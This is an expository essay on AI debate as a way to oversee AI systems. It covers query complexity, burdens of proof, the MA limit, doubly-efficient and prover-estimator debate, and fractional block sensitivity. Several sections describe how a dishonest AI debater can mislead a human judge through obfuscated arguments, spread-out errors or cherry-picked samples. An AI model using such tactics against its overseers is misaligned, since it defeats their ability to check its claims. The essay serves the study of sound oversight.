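The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally. Alice has to know the state halfway through a computation of $10^{30}$ steps, and Bob has to know which of her claims about the two halves is false. No real system can do this for every problem in PSPACE, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They compare debate to a game of Go between professionals. Whether a move is good depends on every possible continuation, but an amateur who watches one game and counts the score has some evidence about which player is stronger, though that evidence is weaker if the players play badly.

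### How little the judge has to read

A judge may run out of time reading a long transcript, even when each step is easy to check. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits of the input and the debate transcript the judge needs to inspect. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that guarantees a correct verdict.

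Their main method has Alice write out an entire computation while Bob points to one mistake in it. Picture the computation as a circuit of $s$ gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob gives the number of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, which takes about $\log_2 s$ bits. The judge reads that number, then reads three bits of Alice's record: the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is

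$$\log_2 s+3,$$

or about 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates. Alice's record amounts to a universal claim, that every gate's output follows from its inputs, and Bob has to produce the exception. If she made no mistake, any gate he names will pass the check.

The same trick lets the judge read less of other debates. Alice and Bob first debate in the usual way. Alice then writes out every step the judge would have taken to evaluate their debate, and Bob points to a faulty step. The judge can then decide any problem in PSPACE/poly by reading only $O(\log n)$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the input. (PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a short piece of advice that depends only on the input's length.) Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, that every problem the judge can decide by reading so few bits is in PSPACE/poly.

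The judge can't do much better than this. The judge may choose where to look next after reading each bit, so there are fewer than $2^\ell$ places it could look in $\ell$ readings. If there are fewer than $n$ such places, some bit of the input can never affect the verdict. A problem whose right answer depends on every bit therefore needs at least about $\log_2 n$ readings. Letting the judge choose places at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this bound by only three readings.

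Another protocol, for circuits made of "and" and "or" gates, closely follows Hintikka's game. At an "and" gate, the debater who claims that the output is 0 points to an input that is 0. At an "or" gate, the opponent points to an input that is 1. The debaters move down through the circuit until they reach one bit of the original input, which the judge reads. The number of bits the judge reads in total is at most one more than the circuit's depth, so this works best for shallow circuits.

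Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit input requires only around 20 readings, however complex the problem. That figure is roughly the lower bound. Their upper bound depends on the size of the circuit that the judge's procedure would need, and with $n^2$ gates instead of $n$, the formula gives about 43. This is still very few, but each reading is a single bit at a known place in a formal record, and a person judging an argument in English has no such record to consult. The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether the judge would still need so few readings if that power were limited.

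### Protocol rules that move the burden

A debate's rules can make a debater's task easier or harder without changing what "every" and "some" mean. For example, they can allow or forbid going back on a choice. In one of Lorenzen's dialogues, the proponent states "$p$ or not $p$", and the opponent asks which. The proponent may not assert $p$, a basic fact that the opponent hasn't stated yet, and so answers "not $p$". The opponent challenges this by stating $p$. The proponent would now like to change the earlier answer to "$p$", which the opponent has just granted. The rules for classical logic allow this, and the proponent wins. The proponent loses under the rules for intuitionistic logic, which forbid the change because asserting "A or B" requires a proof of one of the two. Irving and colleagues' ban on replying "wait, Hawaii" resembles the intuitionistic rule, because Alice has to choose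 her example and keep to it.

Their treatment of long proofs adds a different commitment. When Alice says that Lemma 23.8 is the *first* mistake in the proof, she names a faulty line and also accepts every line before it:

$$\neg V(i)\wedge\forall j<i\;V(j),$$

where $V(i)$ means that line $i$ is valid. Bob replies that the lemma follows from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6, both of which come earlier. Alice can't reject them, so she has to find fault with the way Bob derives the lemma. If she had said only that the lemma was a mistake, she could have answered each of his arguments by denying one of its premises, and the debate might never have reached a step that the judge could check.

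The final step may still contain words that the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Suppose the debaters agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can see that its uniqueness follows from what Alice has accepted, and gives Bob the win.

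An honest Alice can always follow the rule in principle, since any proof with a mistake has a first mistake. In practice, following it is harder than finding an error. Suppose Lemma 23.8 is wrong, but Alice didn't notice that a theorem on page 200 is also wrong. Bob may be able to derive the lemma correctly from the false theorem, which Alice has already accepted.

Barnes and colleagues found that people needed even more explicit rules. In 2019 their team at OpenAI ran debates on short physics puzzles. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The dishonest debater often avoided committing to anything when the debaters could write freely. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater claimed not to understand and asked another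 question.

In each round of the team's revised format, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Each supports its position with two to four short statements and then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater may cede an objection, which makes it part of the argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the winner of that round wins the whole debate. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. At the end, the judge decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection added or without it.

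Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with the false claim that there are 9 primes up to 20. The honest debater objects that there are 8. No single number refutes the claim, so the dishonest debater has to say where the 9 primes are, and puts 5 of them at or below 10. The honest debater objects that there are only 4. The dishonest debater then says that 2 of those 5 lie "between 5 and 10", and the honest debater replies that there is only 1. The judge can settle this by checking a few numbers, of which only 7 is prime. Irving and colleagues describe a similar procedure for the primes up to $2^n$, which halves the range about $n$ times and leaves the judge one number to test.

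The word "between" was ambiguous. If it included 5, there would be two primes in the range, but the dishonest debater would have counted 5 twice. The honest debater therefore asked a separate copy of the opponent whether 5 was included, because the copy could not adjust its answer to suit later stages of the debate. The copy answered that 5 was not included, which made the claim false.

In this format, the debater who claims 9 has to break the total down, and the one who objects has to choose a part and give a better figure. Barnes and colleagues wanted both sides to produce something because honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack the other side's case than when they also made their own. They observed this informally and do not report a measured difference. Still, it suggests that the burden of production can be a handicap in front of a human judge even when the honest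 debater knows exactly what is wrong.

### Burdens of proof in law and argument

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. A party with the burden of production has to bring forward some evidence on a point or lose the point without any weighing of evidence. A party with the burden of persuasion loses if the judge or jury is still not convinced after hearing everything. These duties can fall on different parties. In an English murder trial, a defendant who claims self-defence needs to point to some evidence for it. The prosecution then has to disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt.

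Hintikka's rules correspond to the burden of production. They require Bob to name the list, but they set no standard for how convinced a judge should be, because each game ends with a simple claim that is either true or false. In a debate, the default rule serves as the burden of persuasion, since it determines who wins when nobody has shown a refutation.

Roman lawyers had a maxim that the duty of proof lies with the one who asserts, not the one who denies. If Alice opens with "every list comes back sorted", the maxim requires her to prove it, whereas the game rules require Bob to name a list that comes back unsorted. Many modern institutions follow the maxim when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, a company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that the drug is safe enough, and regulators may refuse approval without finding a patient it harmed. The company cannot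 test every future patient, so it runs trials that would probably reveal a serious danger.

Argumentation theorists, who study how people reason in discussions, have adopted the legal distinction. Some add a tactical burden, which falls on whichever side would lose if the discussion stopped now. In the vacation debate, this burden changes sides with every new statement. A debater can have the tactical burden without having made an existential claim at the start.

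Aristotle's *Topics*, a handbook for formal disputes between a questioner and an answerer, contains an early rule about who must produce a counterexample. If the answerer has agreed to many particular cases but still rejects the general claim, the questioner may demand a counterexample. *Aristotle on Universal Quantification* (2016) interprets this rule as a move in one of Lorenzen's dialogues. Aristotle's questioner must go through favourable cases before making the demand, whereas in Hintikka's game Bob has to name a list as soon as Alice has made her claim.

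## Why a short counterexample can be hard to find

The rules of a debate can require Bob to name a faulty step in Alice's argument, but he still has to find one. If Alice claims that every step is correct, Bob can refute her by pointing to a single false step, however long the argument is. But the work needed to find that step can grow in proportion to the argument's length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. One such comma refutes the claim that every clause of a contract is right. A lawyer can confirm the mistake quickly once somebody points to it, but finding it may mean reading the whole contract.

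In the halving game behind the PSPACE result, Bob can narrow a million steps to one in 20 choices, provided he can tell each time which half contains the mistake. If he has to guess each time, he reaches the false step about once in a million attempts, no better than examining one step at random.

### The factors of RSA-2048

In *Debate update*, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any prime factors other than itself. A quick test shows that it is composite, the product of smaller numbers, but doesn't reveal what they are.

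The honest debater reports the result of the test and proves that the test is reliable. The proof makes two claims, that a certain lemma is true and that, if it is, the test always identifies composite numbers correctly. The dishonest debater also makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some chosen number $X$ and that it has none above $X$. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but not which. Anyone who could tell, for any $X$, whether RSA-2048 has a prime factor below $X$ could find the smaller factor by halving the range about a thousand times, but nobody knows how to factor RSA-2048.

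The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that one of its two parts must be wrong but it's hard to say which. If the debate continues into either argument, the judge eventually reaches a small claim that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. All these small claims are true in the honest argument, and nearly all of them are true in the dishonest one. The judge could tell the two arguments apart by checking enough of the honest one to be sure it contains no error. But if there is time for that, the debaters could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human could check every line.

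Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat a real debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the primality proof would be fairly easy to find, whereas a factor of RSA-2048 would not. A failed search would then be good evidence for the proof but almost no evidence for the claims about factors. They worry more about arguments for which nobody can tell the judge how likely a search was to succeed. Mathematicians have sometimes believed a faulty proof for years without finding the mistake.

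### Obfuscated arguments in the physics debates

Barnes and Christiano call arguments of this kind obfuscated. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument has too many steps for an unguided search to find the few that are wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Some honest arguments look to a judge like flawed arguments whose error is hard to find. They are long, their true conclusions depend on nearly every step, and a dishonest opponent insists that there is an error somewhere. The judge cannot tell the two kinds of argument apart if the honest debater cannot show that the opponent would have found an error if there were one.

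Barnes and Christiano report that in the team's debates on physics puzzles, a dishonest debater could often build such an argument in ordinary language. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every question they studied. Their examples concern an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws except by looking at every step, and at the early branches they could not tell which half of the argument contained the mistake.

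The honest arguments that the researchers wrote out for comparison were also unwieldy. They already had around 30 steps with less than half of each written out. The largest disagreement on a final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask. These small differences matter because they accumulate. Thirty independent steps that are each 96% likely to be right have about a 29% chance of all being right.

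Barnes and Christiano report these as observations and do not say how many debates the honest side lost this way. A reader who asked whether other experts could find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The judges were deliberately chosen to be laypeople, who had to answer five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. Still, the debates show that people can produce obfuscated arguments without cryptography.

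### The limit to MA

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real debaters with limited computing power could get some of the benefit of the PSPACE result by opening up small parts of an enormous argument to show that the whole could be trusted. After the experiments, they called this hope "overly optimistic". They concluded that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time computations, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

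MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin supplies a witness, and Arthur checks it. The class resembles NP, except that Arthur may use random choices and may sometimes be wrong. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if there is a polynomial-time randomised checker $M$ such that, for every question $x$,

$$\text{the answer is yes}\;\Rightarrow\;\exists w\;\Pr[M(x,w)=1]>\tfrac23,$$

$$\text{the answer is no}\;\Rightarrow\;\forall w\;\Pr[M(x,w)=1]<\tfrac13,$$

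where $w$ ranges over witnesses of polynomial length. A true answer has some witness that usually convinces Arthur, and a false answer has none.

The limit arises because a judge has reason to trust an unrefuted argument only if an honest opponent would have found any flaw in it. If the debaters are bounded and have no hint about where a flaw is, the argument must be short enough for them to check in full. Such an argument is a polynomial-length witness of the kind that Arthur, the verifier in a Merlin-Arthur protocol, checks.

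Barnes and Christiano admit that the restriction may sound academic, but they think it explains the trouble in their experiments. An expert can be 90% sure of an answer for good reasons and still be unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. The expert relies on concepts that shorten the reasoning and that they trust from experience. Without those concepts, the argument becomes very long, and the expert may be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it.

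This leaves two kinds of argument. Doubly-efficient debate relies on arguments small enough to search completely, and prover-estimator debate relies on arguments robust enough that a false conclusion requires many false steps.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. In its simplest version, Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob points to one mistake, as in the circuit example, but some steps depend on human judgements. If the computation has $T$ steps, each debater does work proportional to $T\log T$, while the number of human judgements the judge needs does not grow with $T$. The honest debater can win with this amount of work against any opponent.

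Bob can read everything Alice has written, so hiding the mistake in it doesn't help her. In the RSA-2048 debate, she could no longer just assert that there is no factor below $X$. She would have to write out the work that establishes it, and any version short enough to write contains a false step that Bob can find by reading.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their design requires the whole argument to exist in a form that people could check with enough time. They leave open whether another design could handle computations with no human-checkable record of polynomial length.

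People's judgements also vary, and a second version of the protocol allows for this. Suppose an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and one instruction is to leave out studies with clearly flawed methods. Alice estimates that three quarters of people would call a certain study flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at that one study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to her estimate.

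Small errors in many such estimates could add up, so the guarantee requires that if no judgement's probability changes by more than $\delta$, the probability of the final answer changes by at most $K\delta$. The judge then needs a number of ratings proportional to $K^2$. If the conclusion requires all $T$ judgements to come out the same way, $K$ can be as large as $T$, and the judge saves no work. Even for $K=1$, the constants in the written protocol require millions of ratings of the disputed step. The theorem therefore describes how the judge's workload grows and is not a practical estimate of its size.

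### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what Bob has to produce. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for them and doesn't have to say which one is false. Alice then picks one sub-claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, so she is now the one who has to find a specific error.

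Alice next splits the sub-claim she picked, and Bob gives probabilities for its parts. Alice gains points if these imply a probability for the sub-claim that differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says each is 90% likely to be true. The one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1 and she earns little. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error falls to about 0.01.

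Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true and her conclusion needs all of them. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He again gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true, which is off by only 0.1. But since he says one of them is false, he must also say that her conclusion is certainly false, which is completely wrong.

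To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. In the example with ten sub-claims, $\rho$ is 10. If Alice is honest, can answer every sub-claim, and makes a $\rho$-stable argument in each of $d$ rounds, her expected score is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does.

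The guarantee against a dishonest Alice does not require stability. For any strategy she chooses, Bob has a reply that limits her average score to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as Bob's computing budget allows. An unstable argument therefore can't help Alice profit from lying, but an honest Alice who has only unstable arguments will lose.

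These guarantees hold only on average over a set of questions, so a particular verdict may still be wrong. They also assume that Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob then finds his best response to it (a Stackelberg equilibrium). The computation Bob needs includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ sub-claims per round, which is about a billion when $q$ is 10. The proof also uses the true answers to construct Bob's response, so it shows that a good response exists, but training would still have to find it.

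The first preprint also contained an error in its main theorem, caused by defining stability with conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the revised version of July 2026 lists them as authors.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum, where Barnes responded. The technical work impressed her, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for this kind of method, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading. She and Christiano had posed the problem of telling long, fragile honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also rejects the honest ones. She didn't think the protocol solved their original examples.

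Irving agreed, and wanted more experiments with human debaters and more datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments, because he thought the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. In the revised paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that their protocol "mitigates" the problem, and they accept that the protocol can fail even when both debaters know the right answer. They suggest that debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They hope every important question fits one of those descriptions, but they call that hope optimistic. The contract with the misplaced comma seems to fit neither, since a single clause can ruin it and people have to judge what the clauses mean.

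### Measuring how well a lie can hide

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of this difficulty any protocol could avoid. It uses fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily a few wrong sub-claims can change the conclusion while going undetected. This sensitivity equals the smallest $\rho$ for which an argument is $\rho$-stable.

Suppose Alice labels each of $q$ sub-claims true or false, and everyone agrees on a rule for combining the labels into a conclusion. A set $B$ of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing all the labels in $B$ would change the conclusion. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, the sub-claims she mislabelled form a sensitive block, because correcting their labels changes the conclusion to the right one.

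Bob knows which sets are sensitive blocks but not which one contains the lies. He gives each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i$, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and he keeps the overall total as small as possible:

$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad t_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every sensitive block }B.$$

If he picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$, he has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking one that Alice has mislabelled, no matter which ones she lied about.

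A dishonest Alice faces the opposite problem. She wants to spread her lies over as many hiding places as possible without using any one sub-claim too often. If $w_B$ is the weight she puts on block $B$, she solves

$$\rho=\max\sum_B w_B\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_B\ge 0,\quad \sum_{B\ni i}w_B\le 1\ \text{ for every sub-claim }i.$$

If she then chooses block $B$ with probability $w_B/\rho$, each sub-claim is a lie with probability at most $1/\rho$. Both problems are linear programs, meaning that the quantity to optimise and the constraints are linear in the weights. By a standard theorem, the minimum equals the maximum, and this shared value is the fractional block sensitivity.

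The value depends heavily on the form of the claim. Take 99 research papers, where each sub-claim is that a particular paper is sound and supports Alice's view. The definition gives these results:

| Alice's conclusion | Fewest lies that could make it wrong | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 hold | 1 | 99 |
| None of the 99 holds | 1 | 99 |
| This named one holds | 1 | 1 |
| Most hold, with 66 claimed true | 17 | 66/17, about 3.9 |
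| Most hold, with 50 claimed true | 1 | 50 |

For "all hold", a lie about any single paper makes the conclusion wrong, so each paper is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, for a total of 99. The same is true of "none holds". For "this named one holds", Bob puts all his weight on the named paper.

A majority of 99 is 50. If Alice says that $k$ papers support her and most in fact do not, she has lied about at least $k-49$ of those $k$. The best weights treat the $k$ papers alike and ignore the ones she concedes. Each of the $k$ gets a weight of $1/(k-49)$, which gives a total of

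$$\frac{k}{k-49}.$$

This is 50 when $k=50$ and 66/17 when $k=66$. Li and colleagues give a value of 4 for a two-thirds majority because they work with fractions instead of whole papers. Ignoring the papers Alice concedes makes a lie easier to find. If there are 17 lies, a random choice among all 99 papers would find one about one time in six, compared with about one time in four among the 66.

A single false paper refutes the universal claim "all 99 hold", which is the shortest possible refutation. But a dishonest Alice needs only one false paper and can surround it with 98 good ones, so a random check may have only a 1 in 99 chance of picking it. If she claims instead that most hold, and counts 66, Bob would have to discredit 17 papers to refute her outright. But at least 17 of the 66 must be false if her conclusion is, so a random check of those papers has at least a 17 in 66 chance of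 picking a false one. When her claim rests on one named paper, the counterexample is both short and easy to find, because Bob knows which paper to check.

All of this assumes that the debater searches blindly. A debater who can recognise suspicious papers may find the bad one among 99 much faster.

### The same odds over several rounds

Li and colleagues build a debate protocol from Bob's weights. In each round, Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and gives them labels that must support what she has already said. Bob then computes the fractional block sensitivity. If it is above an agreed limit $\rho$, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random according to his weights, and the debate continues with it. After $d$ rounds, a human judges the last sub-claim, and Alice wins if her label is right.

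If Alice's original answer is wrong, each round has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of moving from one false claim to another, unless she breaks a rule and loses sooner. She therefore loses the debate with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^d}.$$

With three rounds and $\rho=4$, Bob catches her in at least one in 64 debates on average. With three rounds of "all 99 hold", where $\rho=99$, the guaranteed rate is one in 970,299. At these rates, the judge would need 293 debates in the first case and about 4.5 million in the second for a 99% chance of catching her at least once. Splitting the universal claim into fewer parts per round doesn't help, because splitting it in two lowers $\rho$ to 2 but a million steps then take 20 rounds, and $2^{20}$ is again about a million.

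The protocol accepts the same kinds of argument as prover-estimator debate but offers stronger guarantees. The bound applies to each question separately instead of to an average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning an honest debater does best by following the protocol whatever the opponent does. Bob only has to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion, not know which of them are false.

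An honest Alice always wins if she can find an argument within the sensitivity limit and label every sub-claim correctly. If her only argument is too sensitive, she loses even though she is right. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should distrust a conclusion that depends on every one of many fuzzy human judgements being correct. That is reasonable when Alice claims a majority of 50 papers to 49. It is less convincing when she claims that a program sorts every list correctly, because that claim may be true and important even though one failing list would refute it.

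### Why a cleverer search doesn't help

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. They treat Bob and the judge as one team that wants to check Alice's answer by asking for human judgements. The team can see the whole tree of sub-claims, choose each question in light of earlier answers, and talk to Alice as much as it likes. Suppose every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least $\rho$. If the team asks $m$ questions, there is always another possible set of human judgements that reverses the correct conclusion but changes the team's chance of accepting Alice's answer by at most

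$$\frac{m}{\rho^d}.$$

The proof uses a sensitive block that the team's usual questions rarely touch. Reversing the judgements in that block would change the right answer, but the team would usually not notice. To keep its error rate at or below $\varepsilon$ whether or not the judgements are reversed, the team needs at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ questions. With an error rate of 10% and three rounds, the minimum is 52 questions for $\rho=4$ and about 776,000 for $\rho=99$.

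Bob's questions count towards the total, so this is a limit on searching. It is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge checks one step but Bob has to go through everything Alice wrote.

The proof depends on two assumptions. The first is that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different, because if 99 sub-claims came down to the same question, one answer would settle them all. The second is that human judgement is a black box that the team can learn about only by asking questions. Some famous results about interactive proofs get past such limits by using the code of the computation they check. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, because it would require reading the code that implements it.

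Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, face the same barrier with one AI system instead of two. They cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation that consults a black box, because the judge has to check every answer if the result depends on all of them. Their own methods therefore need further assumptions. One assumes that the result stays the same when a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers is wrong, and its most efficient version needs a number of checks proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. Another assumes that the black box is a low-degree polynomial, a function with so much algebraic structure that one check is enough. They offer this as a model for databases, but nothing suggests that human judgement has this structure.

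Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation more robust by repeating it, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless raters. It helps less with the bad comma in the contract, because even with three careful readers for each clause, the judge still has to work out which clause to ask about.

The lower bound doesn't account for any knowledge Bob has that he didn't get by asking for judgements. Li and colleagues raise the possibility that a protocol could use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Such a protocol would have to separate arguments in which the debaters would recognise a false part from those in which they would not, as Barnes described in her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. In the RSA-2048 debate, both debaters can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma about primality is right,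 but neither can tell which range of numbers contains a factor. Nobody has yet found rules that let a judge rely on that difference.

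## Claims that no single example refutes

Some false claims have a refuting example that nobody can find. For instance, either prime factor of RSA-2048 would refute the claim that it has none. Other false claims can't be refuted by any single example. If Bob claims that some list crashes a sorting program that in fact never crashes, Alice can't refute him with any one list. She has the same difficulty if he misstates a count, a majority or a probability, and in each case she needs a different kind of evidence.

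### Ruling out every candidate

Popper says that "only a universal statement" could contradict "there are white ravens". To refute such a claim, Alice needs a universal statement that the judge will accept, and in a small domain she can establish one by checking every case. Popper gives the example that every number between 10 and 20 is divisible, except 11, 13, 17 and 19. If Bob claims that the range contains a fifth prime, Alice can refute him by factoring 12, 14, 15, 16 and 18.

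In a large domain, Alice can use a law that rules out every instance, as the conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine. The judge has to accept the law, and the debate rules written by Barnes and colleagues help with this. Their judge assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, and so can treat as true anything both debaters accept. Alice can also question a copy of Bob as he was at the start of the debate, which doesn't know why the question matters. If the copy accepts the conservation of energy, Bob can't then defend a perpetual motion machine. If the copy rejects it, Alice has to defend the law to a judge who may know no physics.

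Barnes met another difficulty when she played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts further from one pipe than from another. She reasoned that without friction it must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she then used the Bernoulli principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. The perpetual motion argument was simpler and might have convinced a judge. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to depend on that, because they expected judges unfamiliar with a subject to be better at ruling on one small claim than at comparing two large arguments.

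Without a small domain or an accepted law, Alice can only refute the candidates that Bob offers. Suppose he names a list, the judge runs the program on it, and the program doesn't crash. Bob loses the debate under the rule against switching examples, but another list may still crash the program. His loss is good evidence that no such list exists only if he would probably have found one if it existed.

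The honest debater can also be the one defending the existential claim. Barnes and colleagues ask whether any string of 0s and 1s satisfies a certain condition. The honest debater has a sound argument that one does, but the argument doesn't identify the string. The dishonest debater splits the possible strings into two groups and claims that neither group contains such a string. The honest debater knows that this is false for one of the groups but not which, as with the factors of RSA-2048. If exactly one string of 100 digits satisfies the condition, guessing which half contains it at each split finds it in one of every $2^{100}$ debates on average.

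### Counting primes by halves

In Barnes and colleagues' debate over the claim that there are 9 primes up to 20, the honest debater narrowed the dispute to a smaller range. If the honest debater had instead pointed out that 15 isn't prime, the dishonest debater could have answered that 15 wasn't one of the nine.

The narrowing works because counts add up. Let $N(a,b)$ be the number of primes greater than $a$ and no greater than $b$. Then

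$$N(0,20)=N(0,10)+N(10,20).$$

A debater who overstates the total must either overstate the count for at least one half or give two counts that the judge can see don't add up. The dishonest debater claimed 5 primes up to 10, which left 4 for the upper half. Since the 4 is correct, the 5 had to be wrong. The same reasoning traces the error in the 5 to the false count of 2 primes from 6 to 10.

The debate stopped there, but the debaters could have continued until only one number was left. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that one prime is 6 or 7 and the other is somewhere from 8 to 10. The first claim is true, since 7 is prime. The honest debater disputes the second, and the dishonest debater eventually has to name a number, say 9. The debate ends there because 9 is 3 times 3, so it isn't prime. The dishonest debater's account of where the primes are has a counterexample, although the original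 count had none.

Halving saves the judge a lot of work. The fastest direct method Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes up to $2^n$ takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, or about $10^{15}$ when $n$ is 100. The debate takes about 100 rounds for the same $n$, although the debaters still need to know the counts.

Averages work in a similar way. If Alice overstates the average wage of a million people by £500 and then gives averages for two equal halves, she must overstate at least one of those by £500 or more. After about 20 halvings, the dispute is over one person's wage, which can be checked against a payslip. But even for a simple statistic, the length of the debate grows with the logarithm of the set's size. Irving and colleagues add that the debaters must be able to describe each subset in terms the judge understands, and must know the statistic for every subset that comes up. An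 economist may know the national average wage without knowing the average for an arbitrary half of the population.

Barnes and colleagues show what can go wrong if the debaters have only estimates. Suppose that both know the true count for a large range, but can count exactly only within small ones. The dishonest debater adds $k$ to the true total, estimates the counts for the two halves and spreads the discrepancy evenly between them. Each half is then too high by about $k/2$, and the honest debater can't tell which half to dispute. After $j$ halvings, the average error is about

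$$\frac{k}{2^j}.$$

If $k$ is 10 and the debaters halve the range ten times, about 10 errors are spread over 1,024 small ranges. An honest debater who chooses halves at random will reach an error in about one debate in a hundred.

Irving and colleagues suggest using the same approach to weigh many pieces of evidence. One debater summarises all the evidence, and the other can challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure whether it works in general.

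### Who draws the sample

A judge who needs only an approximate share can avoid a long debate by testing a random sample. Suppose Alice claims that the program sorts every list correctly, but it fails on 1% of them. The chance that 300 random tests find at least one failure is

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95.$$

In general, if a fraction $p$ of lists fail, about $3/p$ tests give a 95% chance of finding a failure.

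One failure refutes "every list comes back sorted", but it doesn't refute "at most 1% of lists come back wrong". To test the second claim, the judge has to count failures. If exactly 1% of lists fail, a random sample of 300 should contain about 3 failures, and only about one such sample in a thousand would contain 10 or more. Ten failures are therefore strong evidence against the claim.

A claim about "most" of a collection is easy to test by random sampling unless the true share is close to half. Suppose Alice claims that most studies in a very large collection support her, but only 35 of 100 randomly chosen studies do. If at least half of the collection supported her, the chance of a result this low would be at most about 0.2%. But if the true share is 49%, the judge needs to sample about 10,000 studies before the gap from 50% is twice the typical sampling error.

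Sampling works because of a theorem by the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli. Popper calls a stretch of a random sequence a "fair sample" if its frequencies are within some small chosen margin of the true ones. By Bernoulli's theorem, nearly all sufficiently long stretches are fair samples, but short ones often aren't. Ten tosses of a fair coin give three heads or fewer, or seven or more, about a third of the time. In a thousand tosses, the share of heads is almost never that far from half.

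The theorem doesn't apply to examples picked by a debater. If 1% of a million lists fail, Bob has 10,000 failures to choose from and Alice has 990,000 successes. Either of them could fill a transcript with favourable cases. A judge who mistook ten of Bob's failures for a random sample would conclude that the program almost always fails.

The judge, or a random process that neither debater controls, should therefore draw the sample after the debaters have stated their claims. Even a debater who draws at random can cheat by discarding unwelcome samples. If 1% of lists fail, a sample of 100 contains no failures about 37% of the time, so Alice would need about three attempts on average to get one without failures.

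Barnes and colleagues' rules for cross-examination let a debater put the same question to copies of the opponent around ten times and show the judge only one of the answers. If the copies give a damaging answer 10% of the time, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of producing at least one. Quoting it proves that the opponent sometimes gives that answer, which may be enough to expose an inconsistency, but it doesn't show what the opponent usually says.

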